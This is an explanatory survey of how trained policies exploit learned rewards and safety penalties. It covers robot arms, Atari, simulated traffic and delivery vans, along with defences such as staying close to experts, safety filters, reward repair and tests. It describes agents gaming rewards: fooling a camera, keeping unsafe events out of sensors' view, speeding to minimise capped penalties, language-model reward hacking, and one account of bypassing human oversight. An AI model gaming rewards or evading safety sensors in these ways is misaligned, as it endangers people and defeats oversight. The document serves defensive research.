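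With only the red block, a standard adversarial method with some improvements scored about 165 out of a possible 200. With the extra blocks, it scored about 30. The researchers then started the training runs from the block positions in the demonstrations, so that positions no longer distinguished the policy's runs from the expert's. Performance improved a lot, which is good evidence that memorised positions had caused the failure.

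The problem gets worse as the policy improves. The classifier can easily distinguish a clumsy policy from an expert by its movements. Once the policy moves like an expert, only irrelevant differences remain, so the classifier relies on them and its reward becomes uninformative.

The arm received a useless reward, but it couldn't exploit this error because it couldn't choose where the blocks started. A policy can exploit an irrelevant feature when it controls that feature, as with the wipers.

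Held-out demonstrations showed that the classifier had memorised positions. It gave the 100 training demonstrations scores near 1, but mistook 25 new ones for the robot's own runs. Held-out demonstrations wouldn't reveal that a classifier relies on a feature every demonstration shares. In another test, the expert's gripper was a different colour from the robot's, which also made the standard method worse. The classifier would still have recognised new demonstrations with the same gripper as the expert's.

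### Training against a frozen reward

In adversarial training, the classifier keeps changing, so an exploit that works now may fail after the next update. When a policy is trained on a finished penalty, as in the excavator study, it can keep using an exploit because the penalty no longer changes.

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested the difference on nine video games. They fitted a reward model to expert demonstrations and to comparisons between short clips of play, most of them labelled by a program that knew the true score. They kept adding comparisons of new clips as the policy trained. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new policy on it from scratch.

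Ibarz and colleagues froze learned rewards and trained new policies on them in Atari games. These policies did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye than policies trained while the reward was still being updated, and significantly better in none of the games, even though a fixed reward should have made learning easier. In those three games, the predicted reward kept rising while the true score collapsed. Persistent hacking appeared only with frozen rewards. While the reward was still being updated, exploits didn't last, because clips of them soon came up for comparison and received bad labels.

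The frozen models had already produced successful policies, so a penalty that worked for one policy may still fail for another that explores differently. Expert logs can't correct this failure because they contain no examples of the new policy's exploits.

### Recent cases in robotics

Robots now often train on rewards from large vision-language models, which score a video against a written instruction. These models are trained on far more data than a few expert recordings, but they still make mistakes that a policy can exploit. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind robotics model, gave the top score to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel instead of placed on it.

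In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026), a general vision-language model checked whether a simulated arm had fitted a nut in place. It often signaled success too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs, the policy's predicted reward kept rising, but the policy never completed the task.

That failure is easy to notice from the true success rate, but Luo and colleagues found one that is much harder to spot. Their robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and sometimes opened the upper drawer instead. They trained it on scores from Robometer and RoboReward-8B, two reward models made for robots, and compared the results with training on the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. Before training, the robot opened the right drawer in 17.2% of runs and failed by opening the wrong one in 14.1%.

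| Training reward | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward-8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's own record | +13.9 | +1.6 |

All three rewards appeared to work when judged by success rate alone. The difference in wrong-drawer rates also appeared on a real arm, where over 120 trials each, the rate was 8.3% for the original policy, 24.2% after Robometer training and 10.0% after training on the simulator's record.

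Robometer also had high overall accuracy, but it barely distinguished successes from wrong-drawer failures. It scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but higher than a wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. Wrong-drawer runs made up about 17% of the failures, so the overall figure mostly reflected easier cases in which the robot achieved little.

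Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula for training that keeps a policy close to its starting point:

new frequency ∝ old frequency × exp(score / β)

A larger β keeps the policy closer to the starting policy. Suppose successes and wrong-drawer failures both score 0.6, other failures score 0.1, and β is 0.5. The share of successes then rises from 17% to 30%, wrong-drawer failures rise from 14% to 25%, and other failures fall from 69% to 45%. Wrong-drawer failures become more common because they score higher than the other failures, even though they score no higher than the successes.

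To test this explanation, the researchers used a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube with a decoy cube nearby. Before training, they predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. In that arrangement, training raised the share of runs in which the robot stacked the decoy from 20% to 69%. The share didn't increase in the other two. Because the researchers made the prediction first, this result is much better evidence for their explanation than if they had only explained it afterwards.

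The formula depends only on the scores, so it should also apply to safety penalties learned from demonstrations, although none of these rewards is one. Suppose a van's penalty scores crashes badly but scores a quick delivery that passes close to cyclists almost as well as a safe one. Training could then replace failed trips with both kinds of delivery. Deliveries would rise and crashes might fall, but close passes would become more common.

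### Routes specific to safety

A safety penalty often relies on a sensor to detect unsafe events, so a policy can avoid the penalty by keeping those events out of the sensor's view. Researchers have observed this with task rewards. Skalse and colleagues cite a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead fooled the reward model by moving between the camera and the object. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems, including one in which a system bypassed human oversight of a physical manipulation task. Such accounts don't establish how common this behaviour is.

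A policy could exploit safety sensors in the same way, though this is an inference. If a van's penalty counts pedestrians within two metres of its front camera, the van would score better by reversing down a crowded street than by driving forwards. Training can find this without any representation of the camera, as long as the van sometimes reverses and scores higher when it does.

We can infer that a policy could also take many small risks that the penalty ignores. Suppose the penalty applies only when the van comes within 0.5 seconds of a collision. The experts usually left 1.5 seconds, but the policy saves time by leaving 0.6. If one in 100,000 of these manoeuvres ends in a collision, and each of 1,000 vans makes 200 of them a day, the fleet will average two collisions a day from manoeuvres that carried no penalty. A learned penalty can have the same gap without an explicit threshold,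 for example if its designers trained the network to give costs near zero around the experts' states and it also gives low costs too far from those states.

A policy can also accept the penalty when the task reward is large enough, as the van did with the urgent parcel. This is the right choice if the penalty matches the real harm, but it is gaming if the penalty is too low. Many learned penalties have a ceiling. For example, if designers stop a classifier's output D from falling below 0.01, the penalty −log D cannot exceed about 4.6 per step. Driving slowly through an empty square and speeding through a crowded one may then receive the same penalty per step.

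Speeding may even reduce the total penalty. At ten steps per second, crossing a 100-metre square at 5 m/s takes 200 steps and incurs a penalty of 920 if every step is penalised at the ceiling. At 20 m/s, it takes 50 steps and incurs 230. This is also an inference, but it doesn't require the policy to behave unusually. If the parcel is worth enough to justify crossing the square, the most dangerous way of crossing it incurs the smallest penalty.

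## Training and running a policy with a learned penalty

A van that speeds through a crowded square to reduce the time it is penalized is doing something none of the recorded drivers did. Designers can discourage this by penalizing the policy for departing from the experts' behavior. They can also assume the highest plausible penalty where the learned penalty is uncertain, correct the penalty as its errors appear, or have a separate system check the policy's actions before they reach the controls.

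### Staying close to the experts

Training can start from a *base policy* that copies the experts and penalize moving away from it. The penalty can depend on how much the two policies' action probabilities differ in each state, or on how much their visits to states differ. Action probabilities are easier to compare because a program can read them directly from both policies. But a single unusual action can take the van somewhere it stays for a long time, so policies with similar action probabilities can still differ greatly in the states they visit.

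Suppose a trip lasts 10,000 time steps and one turn leads into the flooded underpass, where the van spends 300 steps. The base policy takes that turn on one trip in 1,000, and the new policy takes it every time. Inside the underpass, both policies steer identically. Their action probabilities therefore differ at just one step, where the KL divergence is ln 1,000, or 6.9. Averaged over the trip, that is 0.0007 per step. Measured by visited states, the new policy spends 3% of its time in the underpass and the base policy 0.003%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.21. The chi-squared divergence,

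χ² = Σₓ P(x)² / Q(x) − 1

with P for the new policy and Q for the base policy, is about 30. It grows much faster than the KL divergence when a policy goes where the base policy hardly ever went. A designer could multiply the charge on actions until it prevented the turn, but the larger charge would also hold the van to every harmless habit of the base policy.

*Correlated Proxies* proves a guarantee for limits on visited states. Let q be the correlation between the learned and true rewards over the base policy's driving. Let G be the gain in average learned reward over the base policy, and G* the gain in average true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward over the base policy's driving. Then

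G* ≥ (1/q) [G − √((1 − q²) χ²)]

If q is 0.9 and χ² is 30, the learned reward must rise by 2.4 standard deviations before the formula guarantees any improvement in the true reward. If χ² is 0.25, a rise of 0.22 standard deviations is enough. The paper also proves that penalties on action probabilities cannot give such a guarantee in general. For almost any such penalty, there is an environment where a policy improves its score, even after subtracting the penalty, but does worse than the base policy on the true reward.

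The researchers tested both kinds of limit in simulations with plausible but flawed rewards. In the traffic simulation, the reward was average speed, and the trained cars blocked a slip road so that traffic on the motorway could flow freely. The pandemic reward left out the political damage from lockdowns, and the glucose reward gave more weight to saving money on insulin than to the patient's health. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better.

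| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Limit on actions (KL) | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| Limit on visited states and actions (χ²) | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Either limit prevented the collapse. The difference between them was largest for glucose, where giving slightly less insulin at each step looks almost normal but gradually takes the patient far outside the healthy range. These results use the best strength of each limit, judged by the true reward. A designer without the true reward can't choose the strength that way or measure q.

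Keeping a policy close to the base policy also limits how much it can improve. The algebra behind the guarantee implies that the average true reward can rise by at most √χ² standard deviations. With χ² held to 0.25, a policy can gain at most half a standard deviation, even if the learned reward is perfect. This limit can rule out most of the possible gain, as in the pandemic results, where the limited policies recovered only a small part of what training on the true reward achieved. The guarantee also doesn't cover a policy that enters states the base policy never visits. A van held strictly to the old routes will never use a new bypass, even one that is safer and quicker.

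### Assuming the worst where the reward is uncertain

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, start from the observation that designers write a reward with certain situations in mind. They treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and as good evidence only for those situations. Their method works as follows:

1. Find how a robot following the written reward would behave in the environment it was written for, and average the features of that behaviour.
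2. Consider many possible true rewards, and give more probability to those under which that behaviour is good compared with the alternatives.
3. In a new environment, draw a sample of these rewards and choose the plan whose return is best when the worst reward in the sample applies.

One way to do step 2 is to treat the behaviour as expert demonstrations and run maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on them. The same idea should therefore work for a penalty fitted to real demonstrations, with the designer keeping all the penalties that fit the data instead of only the best one.

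The robot was tested in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer's map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, with no lava, and the reward was higher for reaching a target quickly and staying off the grass. The robot then had to cross maps that were 5% lava. Because the weight on lava could not affect behaviour on the designer's map, the sampled rewards gave lava different weights, and the worst of them penalised it heavily. This robot entered lava less often than one that optimised the reward as written.

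In a harder version, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numerical readings for each cell. It still avoided lava well when the designer had fitted the reward directly to the readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, while the cautious robot did worse because it reasoned from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels. Those labels are not a simple weighted sum of the readings, so it was harder to find rewards that matched the behaviour and to judge how uncertain those rewards were. Both problems could affect vehicles whose perception software assigns every object one of a fixed list of types before any penalty applies.

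Suppose none of the roads in the van's records was ever flooded. Penalties of 10, 0 and −5 per step in floodwater would then fit the records equally well. Planning for the worst case means using the penalty of 10, so the van takes a detour. It would also avoid a road with a new kind of surface, even if that road were safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this drawback, noting that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava.

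The worst case also depends on the baseline against which rewards are measured. If parking scores zero under every reward, the van stays parked unless some plan scores above zero under all of them. In a preliminary comparison, the best baseline was the robot's average behaviour in the original environment, probably because the new maps were similar to the old one. The method also needs at least one candidate reward close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues considered only rewards that were weighted sums of features, on maps small enough to solve the planning problem repeatedly.

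### Repairing the reward with comparisons

Neither safeguard corrects the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, which dates from October 2025, does so by asking which of two runs is better. It needs a reference policy, which may be mediocre, and repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record runs from this policy and from the reference policy.
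3. Ask a person to choose the better run in each pair.
4. Fit a correction, added to the original reward, that makes the preferred runs score higher.

The model of the person's choice is

P(run 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are the corrected returns. Suppose a run through the underpass has a return of 12 and a run on the ring road has 10, but the person prefers the ring road. The current reward gave that answer a probability of only 12%. Subtracting 4 from the underpass run raises it to 88%, and so does adding 4 to the ring-road run.

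The method favours correcting a wrong ranking by subtracting reward from the less preferred run, rather than adding reward to the preferred one. One extra term in the fit keeps the correction near zero on the preferred run, and another keeps it near zero on both runs when the original reward already ranked the pair correctly. Both terms weaken as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows. Without them, the corrected reward tended to reinforce the reference policy's mistakes.

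In the same traffic, glucose and pandemic simulations, the repaired rewards produced policies that beat the reference policy, and no alternative had done better by the end of the comparison budget. After two rounds, the method was well ahead for glucose and the pandemic, and level with the best alternative in traffic. It also outperformed the limit on visited states, even though the researchers had used the true reward to tune that limit. Some reference policies copied only a few demonstrations, which puts any method that must stay close to those policies at a disadvantage.

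A program, not a person, made these comparisons, choosing the better run in each pair using their true returns, with some random errors. Each round used 361 comparisons for traffic, 1,521 for glucose and 6,241 for the pandemic. At 30 seconds per comparison, one round would take a person about 3, 13 or 52 hours, respectively. Each round also requires training a new policy, and some of the runs will be dangerous, so for vehicles the method should be run in a simulator.

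The researchers then kept the repaired rewards fixed and trained policies for longer than they had during the repair. Results in the traffic and pandemic tasks stayed the same or improved, but glucose control eventually got worse. Ibarz and colleagues saw the same kind of decline with frozen rewards in Atari games. A likely reason is that comparisons correct the reward only in situations that earlier policies reached, and longer training can take a policy into new ones. This suggests collecting comparisons for as long as training continues, or stopping training when the comparisons stop.

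All the original rewards were hand-written, so the method's performance on a penalty learned from demonstrations is unknown. It should suit penalties that are too low in unfamiliar states, because the fit tends to lower the reward there. A penalty that is too high, like the one for pulling over for ambulances, requires raising the reward instead. The glucose result is encouraging here, because the original reward in that task also penalised good treatment for its cost.

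### DriveIRL

A car can also use a learned score while hand-written rules restrict its choices. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system, DriveIRL. The researchers built it at Motional, a self-driving car company, and drove it on the Las Vegas Strip. According to the paper, it was the first planner based on inverse reinforcement learning to drive a car in dense city traffic.

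The first stage generates 50 to 150 possible paths. Each combines a constant acceleration, from −5 m/s² (hard braking) to 1.5 m/s², with a curve that brings the car back to its route. Hand-written code ensures that the car can physically follow every path, so only the choice among them has to be learned.

The second stage is the safety filter, which rejects the proposed path if the gap to the vehicle ahead would ever fall below 1.5 metres. To predict the gap, it assumes that every other vehicle brakes at 3.5 m/s², and that the car follows the path for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s², with a limit on how suddenly the braking builds up. If both vehicles are travelling at 10 m/s (36 km/h), a path that holds this speed passes only when the gap is at least about 21 metres. Anyone can check this rule by hand and see where it stops working. For example, the filter's assumption is wrong for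 a vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s², as the van in the earlier example can on a dry road.

The third stage scores the remaining paths with a neural network of about 88,700 parameters. Its inputs include the time to a predicted collision, the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes) and the speed limit. The training data were 182,032 scenes of 11 seconds each, about 556 hours in total, from skilled drivers in Las Vegas. The researchers left out lane changes because they mainly wanted the car to learn to follow traffic. For each scene, they found the proposed path closest to the one the driver took and used the maximum-entropy formula to train the network to make that path the most probable choice. The sum Z covers only the proposed paths, which avoids the repeated planning that makes the method computationally demanding in other settings.

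The filter mattered in training as well. When the researchers let the closest path be one that the filter would reject, the collision rate in simulation was 3.6%, compared with 0.1% when they removed those paths first. Removing the time to collision from the network's inputs raised the rate to 5.5%. On a separate test set, the researchers ran the learned score with and without the filter, and compared it with a standard hand-written model of car-following:

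| Planner | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score with filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.971 |
| Learned score alone | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.986 |
| Hand-written car-following model | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.987 |

The filter cut tailgating by almost two-thirds and slightly reduced the car's progress. The collision rates are harder to interpret. If they are fractions of the 3,000 test scenes, they correspond to about three collisions with the filter and nine without. Other vehicles also repeated their recorded movements whatever the car did, so some collisions might not have happened in real traffic.

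On the road, a trained operator sat ready to take over. Without the filter, the car drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route (80%). The operator took over where the rules required it, such as in construction zones, and twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, the car drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles (81%), and the operator took over only where the rules required it. The tests show that the design could handle heavy traffic and vehicles cutting in, but two incidents in under 20 miles are too few to show much about how much safety the filter added.

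### Apollo World

Baidu's World Model Team takes a different approach in *Apollo World* (November 2026), which describes a simulator for the company's robotaxis. The part that controls the surrounding traffic first learned to imitate recorded movements, then practised on situations that its own predictions had produced. Neither stage penalises collisions directly. A predicted path that clips another car can be only centimetres from the recorded one, so the collision adds little to an imitation loss.

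A third stage therefore adds reinforcement learning with hand-written penalties. The penalty weight is 10 for a collision or for crossing a hard boundary, and 2 for leaving too little clearance. Slow progress and departures from the recorded path have smaller penalties. A KL penalty keeps the policy near a frozen reference policy, and imitation learning continues during this stage.

| | Imitation | Plus practice on its own predictions | Plus explicit penalties |
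|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate | 1.60% | 1.51% | 0.60% |
| Collisions with the robotaxi | 0.34% | 0.32% | 0.07% |
| Goals reached | 77.3% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Average position error over four seconds | 0.79 m | 0.74 m | 0.78 m |

Practice alone barely changed the collision rate. Adding the explicit penalties then cut it by 60%, but made the match to the recordings slightly worse. The KL penalty limits actions, and *Correlated Proxies* found no general guarantee for that kind of limit, but the penalties for leaving the recorded path also limit where a vehicle can go.

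The simulator also checks each predicted movement as it runs. If one fails, a conventional planner proposes a replacement, which must pass the same checks. The team switched this fallback off to measure the model's own behaviour. The table is evidence that explicit penalties correct a weakness of imitation, but it doesn't measure safety on the road, because the penalties are used to train simulated traffic and not the robotaxi's own policy.

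### Control barrier functions

DriveIRL's filter accepts or rejects a whole path. A *control barrier function* gives a filter that can adjust an action by just the amount needed. It is a function B of the state that is zero or positive where the system is safe and negative where it is not. The filter allows an action only if

dB/dt + αB ≥ 0

where α is a positive constant. Far from the boundary, B may fall quickly. Near the boundary it may fall only slowly, and at B = 0 it may not fall at all. A system that starts safe then stays safe, provided that the model of its dynamics is right and some available action always meets the condition.

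For a van at distance d from an obstacle, with speed v and maximum braking rate b, a natural choice is

B = d − v² / (2b)

This is the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. Take a speed of 20 m/s, a braking rate of 8 m/s² and α = 1 per second. At 45 metres, the van may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 40 metres it must brake at 2 m/s² or harder, and at 25 metres it must brake fully.

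In work from October 2025, Yang and Sibai learn B from demonstrations. They infer a constraint from what the experts avoided, use it to label new simulated runs as safe or unsafe, and fit a neural network B to the labels. The method requires known dynamics, a goal-seeking reference controller and demonstrations that cover the safe states. Using a neural network also means losing the formal guarantee, because nothing ensures that B meets the condition in every state.

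A training shortcut explains part of the 17.1% crash rate in Yang and Sibai's quadrotor test. To save time, they used a coarse search over possible actions instead of the filter until the last round. Training without the shortcut took 25% longer and lowered the crash rate to 9.3%. Wrong labels probably explain most of the remaining gap between 9.3% and the 1.5% crash rate achieved with correct labels.

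Those wrong labels show why a filter learned from the experts' records gives weak protection against errors in a penalty learned from the same records. Suppose the penalty and the filter each miss 1% of dangerous situations. If their errors are independent, only 0.01% get past both. If neither has any data on flooded roads, they may miss the same situations, in which case the combined figure stays near 1% and the filter adds almost no benefit in the cases that matter most.

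Information about danger has to come from something other than the demonstrations. In *Safe Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Control Barrier Function*, Yang, Chen and Gombolay (2022) couldn't ask people to demonstrate dangerous states, so they wrote code to collect 1,024 states in which the vehicle was too close to an obstacle. They used these to train a barrier function alongside adversarial imitation. The collision rate fell from 0.58 to 0.49 for a simulated racing car among eight obstacles, from 1.00 to 0.80 among sixteen, and from 0.61 to 0.31 for a drone. These rates are still far too high for a real vehicle. The barrier only shaped the policy's training and blocked no actions at run time. The key information about danger was a hand-written distance threshold, which a filter could have applied directly.

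Even a hand-written filter may share a weakness with the learned score. In DriveIRL, both use the same perception system's list of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, so neither can account for a pedestrian missing from that list. A more independent filter would use a separate sensor, such as a simple radar that triggers the brakes.

### What to write by hand and what to learn

Designers should start with the hazards they can define and the van can detect: hitting someone, running a red light, leaving the road, and entering floodwater. Experts' records contain almost no examples of these, and mistakes about them do the most harm. Designers should also include rare hazards known from other sources. For the icy bridge, a rule can use the temperature and a weather forecast even if no recorded driver met ice there. Designers should penalize each hazard in training, so that the policy learns to keep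 its distance, and add a run-time check for it.

Designers next decide which of these rules should be hard limits. A hard limit suits harm that no delivery could justify, as long as the van always has a permitted action left, such as stopping at the side of the road. If two hard limits can conflict, designers need to rank them in advance. For lesser harm that is acceptable at a low rate, such as brushing a kerb, a limit on the average is enough, and a Lagrange multiplier can set the weight of the penalty. A limit on the average is unsuitable for running people over, because it allows occasional cases.

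Learning is best suited to the remaining choices, such as how early to brake, how much room to give a cyclist, and how fast to pass a row of parked cars. Skilled drivers show these preferences on every trip. If the learned score only ranks options that have already passed the checks, its mistakes will more often cause delay or discomfort than injury.

Designers should decide last how far the policy may depart from the experts, because the decision depends on how good the copying policy already is. If it is nearly good enough, a tight limit on visited states sacrifices little. If it is poor, designers should loosen the limit and collect comparisons, starting with runs in which the new policy visits states the experts did not. Planning for the worst case is most useful where the van can wait for a person to decide whether it should go on, for example at the entrance to an unfamiliar road.

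## Testing a learned penalty before relying on it

A reviewer has to accept or reject a learned penalty before a van using it goes on the road. The reviewer will probably first see a score on held-out expert runs, which measures how well the fitted reward predicts trips that weren't used to fit it. A bad score is a warning, but a good one is only weak evidence that the penalty works, because the held-out drivers avoided the same hazards as the other drivers.

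Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, compared this score with a harder test, using 3,186 voyages by cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They fitted several rewards to the ships' moves between hexagons about 7 km wide. For each reward, they measured how much probability it gave to the real moves of ships left out of the fitting, and how often a new policy trained on it reached its destination.

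| Reward | Typical probability of the real move | New policies reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, adjusted to each ship (original software) | 28% | 35% ± 24 |
| Adversarial, with potential shaping separated out | 24% | 81% ± 6 |
| Adversarial, same for all ships | 23% | 59% ± 1 |
| Adversarial, adjusted to each ship (new version) | 20% | 59% ± 5 |
| Linear, same for all ships | 17% | 17.5% |
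| Random moves | 15% | 9% |

The reward that predicted best was the second worst for training, and its results varied widely across three runs. Judging the rewards by the complete routes they produced changed the ranking again. The linear reward produced the most realistic routes, typically within about 46 km of the real one, while two of the adversarial rewards produced routes 12 to 14 times too long. The study measured navigation, not safety, but designers fit safety penalties with the same methods.

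### Staged hazards

The easiest test is to compare the penalties for safer and more dangerous behaviour around known hazards. For each hazard, the reviewer stages pairs of short runs in a simulator and checks that the more dangerous run gets the higher penalty. In one pair, the van passes a cyclist at half a metre in the first run and at two metres in the second. In another pair, the van drives into floodwater and reverses out in the first run, and waits at the edge for the same time in the second. Both runs in a pair should have the same start, end and length, because potential shaping then adds the same amount to both and can't change which one gets the higher penalty.

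Some pairs should compare two bad options. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a user who prefers A to B and B to C, and a learned reward that ranks A first but C above B. The agent goes to A, so the mistake stays hidden until A becomes unreachable and the agent goes to C instead. For the van, A might be the ring road, B a slow queue and C the flooded underpass.

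Staged runs should also include accidents. The shaped penalty in the earlier junction example would pass any test in which the van drives in deliberately, but fail one in which it slides in accidentally.

The penalty fails on a pair if it ranks the two in the wrong order or scores them equally. The reviewer should count failures separately for each hazard, since the robot reward had a good overall score even though it could barely detect the wrong drawer. If the penalty ranks all 60 randomly chosen cyclist pairs correctly, then by the rule of three its error rate on such pairs is below about 5%, with 95% confidence. That bound doesn't apply to floodwater, or to a hazard nobody thought to stage. A correct order also doesn't show that the penalty is large enough, so the reviewer still has to calculate how much task reward would outweigh the penalty for one accident.

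### Training new policies on the frozen penalty

Researchers have usually judged a learned reward by the policy that trained alongside it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed that this can hide a bad reward. They fitted rewards to 2,000 comparisons between short clips of a simulated running robot. A program with access to the true reward labelled the comparisons, and the clips came from a policy that kept training on the latest version of the learned reward. For each of several training budgets, the researchers fitted ten rewards, froze them, and trained five new policies from scratch on each.

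When the first policy had more training between rounds of comparisons, it ran better but the new policies ran worse. With the most training, nearly all the clips showed good running, while with the least, they covered the whole range from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that clips of mostly good running gave the reward little information about how to get from flailing to running, which a new policy has to learn. Expert demonstrations are even more skewed toward good behavior, so a penalty learned from them may have the same problem.

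A second experiment showed another cause. An agent earned reward for staying in one of two rooms, and the first policy rarely entered the other, so the data barely covered it. A single network sometimes mistakenly assigned that room a very high reward, and some new policies went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks made these errors smaller, and every new policy then did at least as well as the first. Both experiments used simple tasks. In another small grid, a larger budget did not clearly harm the new policies.

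Gleave and colleagues had already seen this problem with rewards learned from demonstrations. Their agent had to go around a wall to reach a goal. The table gives the true return, where higher is better. Figures for new policies are averages over nine training runs.

| Reward | Policy trained alongside | New policy | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to comparisons | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
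| Fitted to demonstrations, using states | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Fitted to demonstrations, using states and actions | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies trained alongside the two demonstration rewards did about as well as one trained on the true reward, but the rewards were useless for training new policies. In the Arctic study, by contrast, a policy trained alongside one of the rewards reached the goal in only 4% of runs, while new policies trained on the same reward after it was frozen reached it in 59%. So a learned reward can be much better or worse for training new policies than the first policy's performance suggests.

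The Arctic results also show that the new policies should train for a long time, because a short run can miss failures that appear later. With the linear reward, the share of ships reaching the goal rose to 38.5% and then fell to 17.5% as the policy learned to loiter where the reward was high.

If one new policy in five finds a way to exploit the penalty, a test of five runs has a 33% chance of missing the problem, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%. During each run, the reviewer should plot the learned return alongside the simulator's count of accidents. If the learned return keeps rising while accidents increase, the policy may be exploiting the penalty.

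A policy can also fail because the training algorithm is weak. To check whether the reward or the algorithm is at fault, the reviewer can score the failed policy's runs and the experts' runs with the learned reward. If the failed runs score higher, the reward is wrong. If the experts' runs score higher, the algorithm failed to find higher-scoring behaviour, and the test should be repeated with a better algorithm. For the same reason, a pass applies only to the algorithm, simulator and training time used.

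### Changing the dynamics or the task

Next, the reviewer changes one thing about the world and trains new policies again. For the van, useful changes are halving the tyres' grip, doubling the load and closing the ring road. The reviewer can also raise the value of a parcel step by step to find the value at which the van starts to cross the square. The reviewer has to retrain the policies each time, because an old policy may fail for reasons unrelated to the penalty. When Gleave and colleagues moved the wall, policies trained in the old layout ran into it, while new policies trained on the reward fitted to comparisons still did well.

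A reward can pass this test only because the change was too mild. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addressed this by measuring how much time the best policy in the new setting would spend in states absent from the original data. In a simulated recommender system, the researchers increasingly withheld each task's favourite genre. Return fell by about 17 percentage points for every extra 10% of time spent in unfamiliar states with two existing methods, but showed no clear fall with the paper's own method. The researchers left out two other environments, including a simulated motorway, because plausible changes there did not lead to clearly unfamiliar states.

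The same measurement would help with the van. If the new policy still spends 99% of its time in familiar states with half the grip, a good test result is weak evidence about the other 1%, which may include every emergency stop.

If the penalty fails, the next step is to collect demonstrations under other dynamics, such as the wet road in the junction example. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) gives a method for choosing which dynamics to use. The method first cycles through all the available conditions, then selects the one where demonstrations would most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. This substantially reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

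### Finding out what drives the penalty

A penalty can give correct outputs while relying on the wrong parts of its input. *Saliency* methods check for this by measuring how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, applied them to a reward learned for a simple game, in which an agent earned 1 point for covering a goal block placed in one of two corners. The learned reward closely matched the true one.

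The saliency maps showed that the network used only the picture taken after each move, although the true rule also depended on the picture taken before it. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 if it was not. They tested this with handmade pictures. When they removed the goal block, the output was close to 1 even though the agent had not reached a goal. When they included two goal blocks, one covered by the agent, the output was close to 0.

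In a new version of the game with a goal in both corners, the learned reward no longer matched the true one. Policies trained on the learned reward still did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because the learned reward was about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly lower for everything else. But if some object in the game had made the goal blocks disappear, the result would have been disastrous, because the agent would have learned to go to that object.

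Saliency can therefore show what a penalty depends on, but not whether that dependence will harm a policy. In the video game Seaquest, the learned reward depended mostly on the score display. When Michaud and colleagues hid the score, the reward became noisy, but a policy trained on it still scored 540, compared with 712 when the score was visible. They warn that these methods can give false security because they aren't guaranteed to reveal a fault. Saliency is useful in practice for finding possible faults to check with the other tests. If the van's penalty responds strongly to the wipers, the reviewer should stage a wet road with the wipers off.

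Another approach, *IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), starts from the finished policy. It compares a language model's answers before and after training and reconstructs a reward that would explain the change. It then breaks this reward into features and flags those that are unusually active in known cases of reward hacking. Hacked answers scored higher than normal ones on the flagged features 86–91% of the time. But the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking, so it suits exploits that someone has already noticed.

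### Measuring the distance between rewards

A reviewer may have several candidate penalties, learned with different methods or random starting weights, and need to know whether their differences matter. Comparing their outputs directly is misleading. Doubling a whole reward changes every output without changing any decision. If two rewards are both close to zero everywhere, they can be almost equal and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

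EPIC, the distance proposed by Gleave and colleagues, ignores the harmless differences. It removes potential shaping from both rewards, then calculates the correlation ρ between the results over a set of test transitions:

D = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only by shaping, a constant or a positive scale factor, and 1 for exact opposites. If training finds the best policy for the learned reward, then

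regret ≤ 16 K ‖R‖ D / (1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the overall size of the true reward R. K is a coverage ratio like the earlier κ, but it compares the test set with the transitions at any one time step under either reward's best policy.

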